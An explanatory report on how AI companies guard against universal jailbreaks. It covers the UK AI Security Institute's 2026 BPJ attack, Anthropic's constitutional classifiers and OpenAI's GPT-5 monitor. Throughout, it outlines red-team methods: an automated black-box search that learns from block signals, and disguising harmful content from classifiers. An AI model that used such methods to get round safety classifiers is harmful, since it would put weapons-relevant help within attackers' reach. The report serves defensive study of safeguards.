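# The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak finding of February 2026

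## What a universal jailbreak is and how AI companies guard against one

On 17 February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a method called BPJ had broken the safeguards around AI models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The method was an automated search that learned only from whether the system blocked each request. It produced a universal jailbreak against each company's safeguards, meaning a single way of prompting that drew out harmful answers to many different questions, including questions not used in the search.

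The models are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They learn from vast amounts of text, and a capable one learns things its maker does not want it to share, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a company's network. Safeguards are everything a company does to prevent misuse, including how it trains a model and which accounts it closes. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards should block.

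### One answer, many answers, many models

People use the word "jailbreak" for things of very different seriousness. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into one vile remark has jailbroken it, but only for that answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's attack testing, Xander Davies distinguished this from "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information", which is a universal jailbreak.

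*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), defines a universal jailbreak more exactly, as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. A jailbreak can therefore be universal for chemical weapons and useless for hacking. Working on every model is a different property, which researchers usually call "transfer", and a jailbreak can have either property without the other. The institute's February claim was about many questions put to one system, and the institute reported separate results for Anthropic's system and for OpenAI's.

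The usual way to test whether a jailbreak is universal is red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic ran its red-teaming as a bug bounty, which offers outsiders money for reporting flaws. It set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and based the payment on how many of them a participant got the model to answer. Graders then compared the answers' level of detail with that of answers from the same kind of model without restraints. Vague answers to all ten questions would not have counted as a universal jailbreak, nor would a detailed answer to only one.

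### Why breadth matters for weapons work

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a person without training can go wrong at any of them. Sharma and colleagues describe what a model would have to do to bring such a person close to an expert's level. It would have to be reliable, because novices cannot check scientific claims. It would also have to answer nearly all of the user's questions, and in specific terms, since general knowledge of a procedure is rarely enough to carry it out. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, in effect giving the user a version of the model with no safeguards.

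A jailbreak that works throughout a process is clearly far more useful to a beginner than one that yields only occasional answers. Suppose a beginner needs help at twenty points, and a jailbreak works nine times in ten, independently at each point. The chance that it works at all twenty is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. This is a rough figure, since in real cases people try again and can find some steps in a library.

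This argument is about novices. A trained microbiologist stuck on one step might need only one good answer, and a narrow jailbreak could supply it. Anthropic worries about such people too. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that raw access to the best models could speed them up.

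The amount of help a model could give has changed since early 2025. At that time, Sharma and colleagues still wrote about the danger conditionally, saying that good safeguards would reduce it once it became substantial. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that, by its own assessments, Claude Fable 5, released that June, could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, including capabilities the person could find nowhere else.

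### The layers of defence

Companies use several layers of safeguards. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the hope is that the holes do not line up.

Refusal training is the first layer because it is part of the model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff work with the people who train the model, so that it learns to decline harmful illegal requests and to recognise attempts to obtain malicious code. The model can use the whole conversation as context, which makes refusal the most flexible layer. But it has only the user's word for who is asking and why, and it normally has no information about what other accounts are asking at the same time. Refusal is also a fairly weak barrier by itself. For its February tests, the institute got past the models' refusals with a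 basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it described such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the next layer.

That next layer consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Each such judgement is called a flag. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. Sharma and colleagues' example rules for chemistry allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. In the system they describe, one classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or a piece of one), estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

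Each of the two classifiers reads only its own side of the exchange, so Anthropic trained them to complement each other. Both work from the text alone, which doesn't establish who the user is. This matters a good deal in fields where attackers and defenders do the same work, such as security, where professionals break into systems at the owner's request. In a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote that such work can be told apart from an attack only by its context, meaning who is carrying it out and whether they have permission.

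Classifiers also cover only the subjects their makers chose. Davies reported that the institute's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Results also varied between companies, with some of the latest models taking about half an hour and others about five hours. Davies admitted that hours of work are a crude measure, since they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. Still, the gap within one model explains how a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while social media fills up with jailbreaks of its product, because the reports and the jailbreaks often concern different subjects.

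Researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker has no access to a system's internals and must work from its responses alone. According to the institute, an attacker facing a classifier typically learns only whether it flagged each request. Most earlier automated attacks needed more information than that, which was a large part of the reason for thinking these systems were safe from automated attacks.

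A company can also review its logs after a conversation ends. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find problems at the account level. Anthropic says this helps it catch behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence campaigns. Investigators also compare an account's activity with ordinary usage and check it against reports from outside the company. This kind of review can cover many interactions at once, but the model may already have given its answer by the time the review takes place. The institute's main recommendation in February was a related method called batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

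Flags and reviews can then lead the company to warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Because the company can consider the account's history, a ban can punish repeated attempts, which a filter on single requests cannot do. A banned person may try to open another account, though Anthropic says it has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. The institute's search, reported in February, beat the classifiers using accounts that the companies had exempted from enforcement. The institute acknowledged that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

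Identity checks, the newest and least developed layer, determine who may use a model, or who may use it with looser filters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It now also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters on some of its models. These checks identify the user, which no other layer does, but they cannot reveal what a verified person intends or whether someone else has obtained the login. They barely exist for the general public. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut the model off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

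Nearly all of these safeguards require the company to run the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without classifiers, logs or accounts, and can undo its refusal training. Davies reported much less progress in safeguarding such models.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and its developers choose how high the score must be before the system blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives.

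Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. In an invented example, a classifier screens a million requests, ten of them dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, so it blocks about a thousand harmless requests in order to stop nine dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine would have led to, and companies have decided to accept quite a lot of wrongly blocked requests to guard against weapons that can kill large numbers of people.

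Anthropic calls its version of this choice a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably fine, so that only clearly safe requests get through. It made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* attributed the caution to Fable 5's hacking ability, which without safeguards matches that of Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous for general release.

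The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes three types. Minor jailbreaks get a blocked request through but reach only material inside the margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier has probably obtained something harmless. The margin does little against a universal jailbreak, which by definition reaches the harmful material beyond it.

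Filters can also block harmless questions, which lowers a model's scores on tests of ordinary ability. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of 93.18%. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and it dropped to 94th, because its filters had blocked questions that any graduate student might ask.

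Biology had the strictest setting. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. It argued that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which in Anthropic's own testing cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Unlike moving the threshold, making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can reduce wrongful blocks without necessarily letting more harm through. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but it gave no figure for how many the classifier missed.

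Better classifiers will not remove the trade-off entirely, because some requests can serve either legitimate research or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could type the same request, and no classifier threshold can allow it for one and block it for the other. Virology, toxicology and molecular design therefore remained blocked on Fable 5 after the August update, and Anthropic's plan for opening them up relies on verifying who the researchers are.

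### The institute and its access to models

The British government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, and the AI Now Institute (2025), a research group, criticised the accompanying turn towards national security. In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The institute's red team poses as attackers to look for jailbreaks in the leading companies' models. By February 2026 it had found jailbreaks in every model it had tested.

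The institute does this work by invitation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. In practice, its access has been good. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister told Parliament in July that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Because the institute depends on these companies' goodwill, it has a reason to test their models leniently. But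 it has publicly reported breaking every model it has tested, which suggests that it has not been very lenient so far.

The institute's access to models depended on more than the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked the American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. The Straits Times reported the reversal on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same day, the government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

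## Company safeguards from 2023 to January 2026

In 2023, AI companies relied mainly on refusal training to stop misuse, but universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In July 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, showed that software could produce jailbreaks automatically. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* called the method simple and effective. The resulting prompts worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as well as on openly published models.

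More refusal training didn't fix this. When Sharma and colleagues trained a model on attacks that had already succeeded, the training did not reliably carry over to new settings. They also replayed a sample of prompts from their own red-teaming against several set-ups. Many of the prompts were too muddled to get useful detail out of any model, and a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the sample. Refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. A classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and classifiers on both requests and answers reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training, since people had written these prompts to get past a model that already had it, though a real attacker would do the same.

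### Building a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs examples of what to block, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Anthropic had AI write them. A model without safety training writes requests in all the constitution's categories, both permitted and forbidden, along with harmless and harmful answers.

Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks. The researchers then add ordinary harmless requests so that the classifier does not learn to block everything that mentions a chemical.

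They then train the request and answer classifiers on the result. After k tokens, the answer classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ), where y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. Training pushes this estimate towards the correct label at every k. Sharma and colleagues found that the trained classifiers stopped more attacks, blocked fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than an ordinary Claude model instructed to do the judging.

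This design also lets Anthropic respond quickly to new kinds of threat by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without waiting to collect real cases.

### The invited bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested the classifiers against human attackers twice. The first test was the invitation-only bug bounty with ten forbidden questions. Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of them made a serious attempt over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "more than 3,000 hours". The top reward was $15,000.

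The researchers graded each answer with a rubric score, the share of specific technical details, listed in advance, that the answer contained. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of a typical answer from that model, no report passed on more than five. One report had seemed to pass on all ten because of an error in the software around the classifiers.

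The bounty showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a product a company could sell.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it against 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

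The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours and holding more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, cleared them on the sixth and seventh days.

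All four got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged only the team's method to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two did not meet the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Its later summary of the research mentions a "bug bounty program" in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This must refer to the challenge, since no one found a universal jailbreak in the invited bounty.

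Anthropic estimated that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The average for all participants was about 11 hours, so the winners were unusually persistent. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. The 339 participants had all got past the first question, so they were not a random sample.

The challenge was easier for attackers than real conditions in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying it in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses it found. On the other hand, participants had only a week, and a real attacker may be far more motivated than a contestant competing for $20,000.

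Anthropic also argued that the jailbreaks produced worse answers than an unguarded model would. This was true for seven of the eight questions. On the sixth question, for example, successful participants averaged 6.0 rubric points, against 9.6 for the unguarded model. On the second, they did slightly better than the unguarded model, with 4.8 against 4.4. The lower scores on the other seven are weak evidence that jailbreaking made the answers worse, because, as Anthropic acknowledged, participants moved on as soon as they passed a question.

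### What Anthropic deployed in May 2025

The classifiers entered commercial use with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the first model released under a stricter set of company rules. Earlier models had baseline protections, mainly refusal training. The report says Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need more, but could not rule it out. Anthropic designed the stricter rules to stop "sophisticated non-state attackers", a category that excludes governments.

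According to the safeguards report, Anthropic was mainly worried about a person with a basic scientific education who wanted to make a weapon and would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would probably search online for a jailbreak rather than invent one, so Anthropic aimed to make sure there was rarely a good one to find.

Refusal training and the real-time classifiers were Anthropic's first line of defense. The company also ran slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks in use. It paid outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Anthropic let some customers with a legitimate need use the model without the classifiers after vetting them manually.

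Much of the plan depended on fixing vulnerabilities quickly. In a trial, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on machine-generated variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised the false positive rate on one set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

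Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". One day in 5–10 is 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic argued that its safeguards could still prevent catastrophes because building a weapon takes more than a day. If each jailbreak stopped working soon after it became public, an attacker would repeatedly lose the model's help before finishing.

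That argument is weaker when someone finds a jailbreak and keeps it private. Anthropic considered this case unlikely because the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists who were also searching. Nine months later, the institute's automated search produced private jailbreaks of this kind, though the testers had unusual access.

The report also includes a small experiment on whether a jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, and the group with the model without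 safeguards did significantly better than both.

This is encouraging, but with eight people in a group, a moderate benefit from the jailbreak could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade a model as much. It also warned that its deployed classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. The deployed classifiers stopped 98.3% of a stored set of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype, but stored attacks can't adapt to a new defence as people can.

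### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for GPT-5 in August. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the company treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was.

OpenAI considered a slightly broader range of attackers than Anthropic did. It wanted to stop novices from making known biological weapons and experts from getting direct help with them. Working with outside biosecurity specialists, it mapped the stages of turning a known respiratory virus into a weapon and concluded, as Anthropic had, that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

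OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning models to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical help on topics with both good and bad uses. It also added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second AI model, a reasoning model, determines what kind of biological information is present and whether the user may see it. The monitor covers users' messages, GPT-5's answers and its calls to outside tools.

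The other half of the defence was to find and ban people seeking biological weapons, for which OpenAI used software and human experts. It also had measures to catch those who returned under another name, and said it might report extreme cases to the police. With GPT-5, a suspicious request could come from a developer building a product on the model or from one of that developer's customers. OpenAI therefore introduced a label that developers could use to distinguish their users, so that the company could block one user without cutting off a whole business.

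In published tests, the monitor's reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set of examples, which included attacks that had fooled an earlier version. About 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had chosen to accept false positives in order to miss less dangerous material.

Human red-teamers then tested the whole system. In one campaign, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for weapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. In another campaign, participants on a testing platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, of which 277, just under 1%, succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 of these successes and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the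 other two had been wrongly graded as successes.

So most of the jailbreaks got past the model, but the monitor would then have stopped them. But FAR.AI, a research organisation, found a possible way through every layer, though it produced much poorer answers. The institute found a jailbreak that did get through every layer, which OpenAI was patching at release. OpenAI conceded that people might discover more universal jailbreaks later. It was relying on these being hard to find, and on the likelihood that anyone trying would trigger many flags and lose their account first.

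### Constitutional Classifiers++

By the end of 2025, both companies had defences that took skilled people many hours to beat. Anthropic's were still expensive and still had vulnerabilities. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported four universal jailbreaks against their implementation of the older two-classifier design. People had found these after an average of 27 hours of work.

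They first replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, but the new classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair.

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic's researchers added a lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Because a flag at this stage leads to closer inspection instead of a refusal, the first check can flag exchanges on weaker evidence. OpenAI's monitor also has two steps, but its first step sorts conversations by subject, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

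In the final version, the check that uses less computation is a "linear probe". A language model computes many internal numbers as it writes, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's open Gemma models, where a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

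A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same words, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening an intermediate harm score. The researchers instead averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, gave the most weight to the points where the score was highest. This lets the probe score a harmless opening low even if the answer later becomes harmful, and it heavily penalizes confident false positives.

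The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with the exchange classifier's. Anthropic ran the full system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
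|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the system of early 2025. The widely quoted 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the older design, the reduction is closer to 29-fold.

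The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% measured in early 2025. The older design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The company's main gain was a system that needed little enough compute to run on all traffic and refused so rarely that most users would never see a refusal.

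Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

After 30 hours, one person did find what the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that works on at least six of the eight questions. An attack that worked on seven would arguably have been universal under the definition in Anthropic's earlier paper, which requires success on only "the vast majority" of questions in a subject.

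One discovery is also too few to say much about how the designs compare. On average, 198,000 attempts would have found one or two serious weaknesses if the final system had been as weak as the two-stage version without a probe, and three or four if it had been as weak as the oldest design. Finding one is therefore no real evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, and only modest evidence of progress overall. In the final system's favour, its attackers had sample questions, grading guides and better rewards for universal jailbreaks, which attackers of the oldest design lacked.

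In about a year, Anthropic had gone from a prototype that refused 44% of traffic to a system that refused almost none, and rounds of paid attacks totaling hundreds of hours each were producing one partial success or none. Anthropic's belief that it was close to its goal was understandable, but the bounties measured only what their participants could do. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty had found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version without a probe, on which the bounty's participants had found none. The experts used automated tools and needed substantial effort.

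## The institute's safeguard tests from 2024 to 2025

The institute published its first test results under its old name in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the institute tested five models and identified them only by colours such as Red and Purple. It reported safeguard results for four, and basic jailbreaks worked on all four.

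The testers put two sets of harmful questions to each model. One came from HarmBench, a public collection. They wrote the other themselves, choosing questions that few people would need answered for a harmless purpose. They asked each question plainly and then again with a jailbreak. They tuned a separate jailbreak for each model on a small group of questions and then tried it on questions they had held back, which was in effect a modest test for universal jailbreaks.

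When the testers asked without a jailbreak, most models usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of the privately written questions. With the jailbreaks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five tries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Taking the best of five tries makes a jailbreak look more reliable than it is on a single try, although an attacker can also try five times. A jailbreak that works half the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

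The testers then asked the jailbroken models harmless questions on similar subjects and saw no substantial drop in accuracy. This mattered because several of the models could already answer specialist chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. The check was indirect, however, since nobody graded the harmful answers for correctness.

These results were mostly about refusal training, then the companies' main protection. The institute left other layers of safeguards for later work and gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. In October 2024, the institute and its American counterpart also jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Until the end of 2025, the institute shared its results mainly with government and the companies, according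 to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Working with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2025, both companies described tests of their safeguards by the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute prototype safeguards, versions of their models with protections removed, and their internal rules on forbidden content. Anthropic also shared a list of known weaknesses and let the testers see the scores its classifiers assigned, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI let the institute read its monitor's reasoning, turned off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*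 (2025).

An ordinary attacker has none of this. OpenAI said that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the access and the testers' expertise. That is surely true, though it is also in OpenAI's interest to say so. The arrangement was good for finding flaws quickly, but it gave a poor estimate of how long a criminal would take to find them.

At Anthropic, the testers found several universal jailbreaks, as well as ways to mislead early versions of the classifiers and disguise harmful content from them. Anthropic patched some of these flaws and improved its classifiers' ability to recognise disguised material. One universal jailbreak revealed a class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers had also built software that improved attacks automatically, and had recently used it to turn a weaker jailbreak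 into an effective universal one. Anthropic described this software five months before the institute reported BPJ, but did not say whether the British or the American team had built it.

The work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, but others described problems with product configuration or policy enforcement that a better classifier would not have fixed.

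Seven of the attacks found before ChatGPT agent's release were universal. The institute had developed them over four rounds, starting with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI later reproduced all seven on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which shows that a jailbreak can still work on a later model than the one it was made for. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute found several more jailbreaks on GPT-5 that got past the model's refusal training without making its answers worse, but OpenAI's monitor caught the output from all but one.

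According to OpenAI, the institute believed the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many flags.

However, neither company published measurements from before and after the work. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities the testers found, so it was unclear how hard it would be to find others. Someone would have to record the effort each attack takes to know whether patching seven of them makes an eighth harder to find.

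### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute published figures of this kind on 18 December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and they reliably made the systems produce forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the jailbreaks now took much longer to find in some systems.

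Davies had presented most of the same comparisons in his talk at the start of the month, so the talk and the overview are not independent evidence. The times are for an expert to develop a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | over 7 hours (newer) |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
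| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes (open-weight) | about 5 hours (closed) |

The first row received the most attention. An expert red-teamer looked for a single attack that would make the model comply with a high proportion of harmful biology requests. For the older system, the red-teamer used a publicly known vulnerability, which worked on 98% of requests. The newer system required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%.

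The roughly 40-fold increase therefore compares the time needed to reuse a public attack with the time needed to develop a new one. The ten minutes exclude the work of discovering the public vulnerability, and the ratio might be far smaller if that work were counted. The newer system was still an improvement for defenders, because Anthropic's main worry had been a novice searching online for a ready-made jailbreak, and the institute's experts now had to make their own.

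The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours. Its team had been practising for two years. If the team became more skilled over that time, it would have needed fewer hours to break a safeguard of the same strength, so the increase in hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

Other omissions make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Once someone discovers a jailbreak, other people can use it in minutes until the company blocks it. Seven hours is also about one working day, which is not much for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. On the other hand, counting hours of work leaves out the flags the attacker set off, which could have ended a real attempt early. The institute cautioned that the success rates measure whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

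Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* overstated this as "multiple model generations". The institute had tested one system from each end of a six-month period and did not say whether the same company made both. Since two recent models from different companies could differ tenfold, testing a different pair might have shown a much larger or smaller increase.

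### Where the safeguards were still weak

The other rows of the table show that progress was limited. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some systems. The institute attributed the gap between companies mostly to how much they had spent on building and testing defences, and to which models they had chosen to protect. The gap remained in July 2026, when *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

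Biological misuse was the best-defended subject, partly because companies had built classifiers specifically for it. The institute also suggested that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users. Safeguards could be uneven even within a single category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The twenty-minute figure for open-weight models understates their weakness, because developers cannot patch copies that other people are running. The institute saw early evidence that removing harmful material from training data could keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it was unclear how precisely this would work in practice.

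It also estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If dangerous abilities spread at the same rate, even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep those abilities from the public for less than a year. The institute argued that this delay was still worth having, calling it an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and others can strengthen their defences before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

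### Whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak

In March and April 2025, the institute and several AI companies sponsored a public contest. Its data allowed the institute to check whether the problem shrinks as models improve, as some people expected when Davies entered the field. They thought a sufficiently intelligent model would understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse to help.

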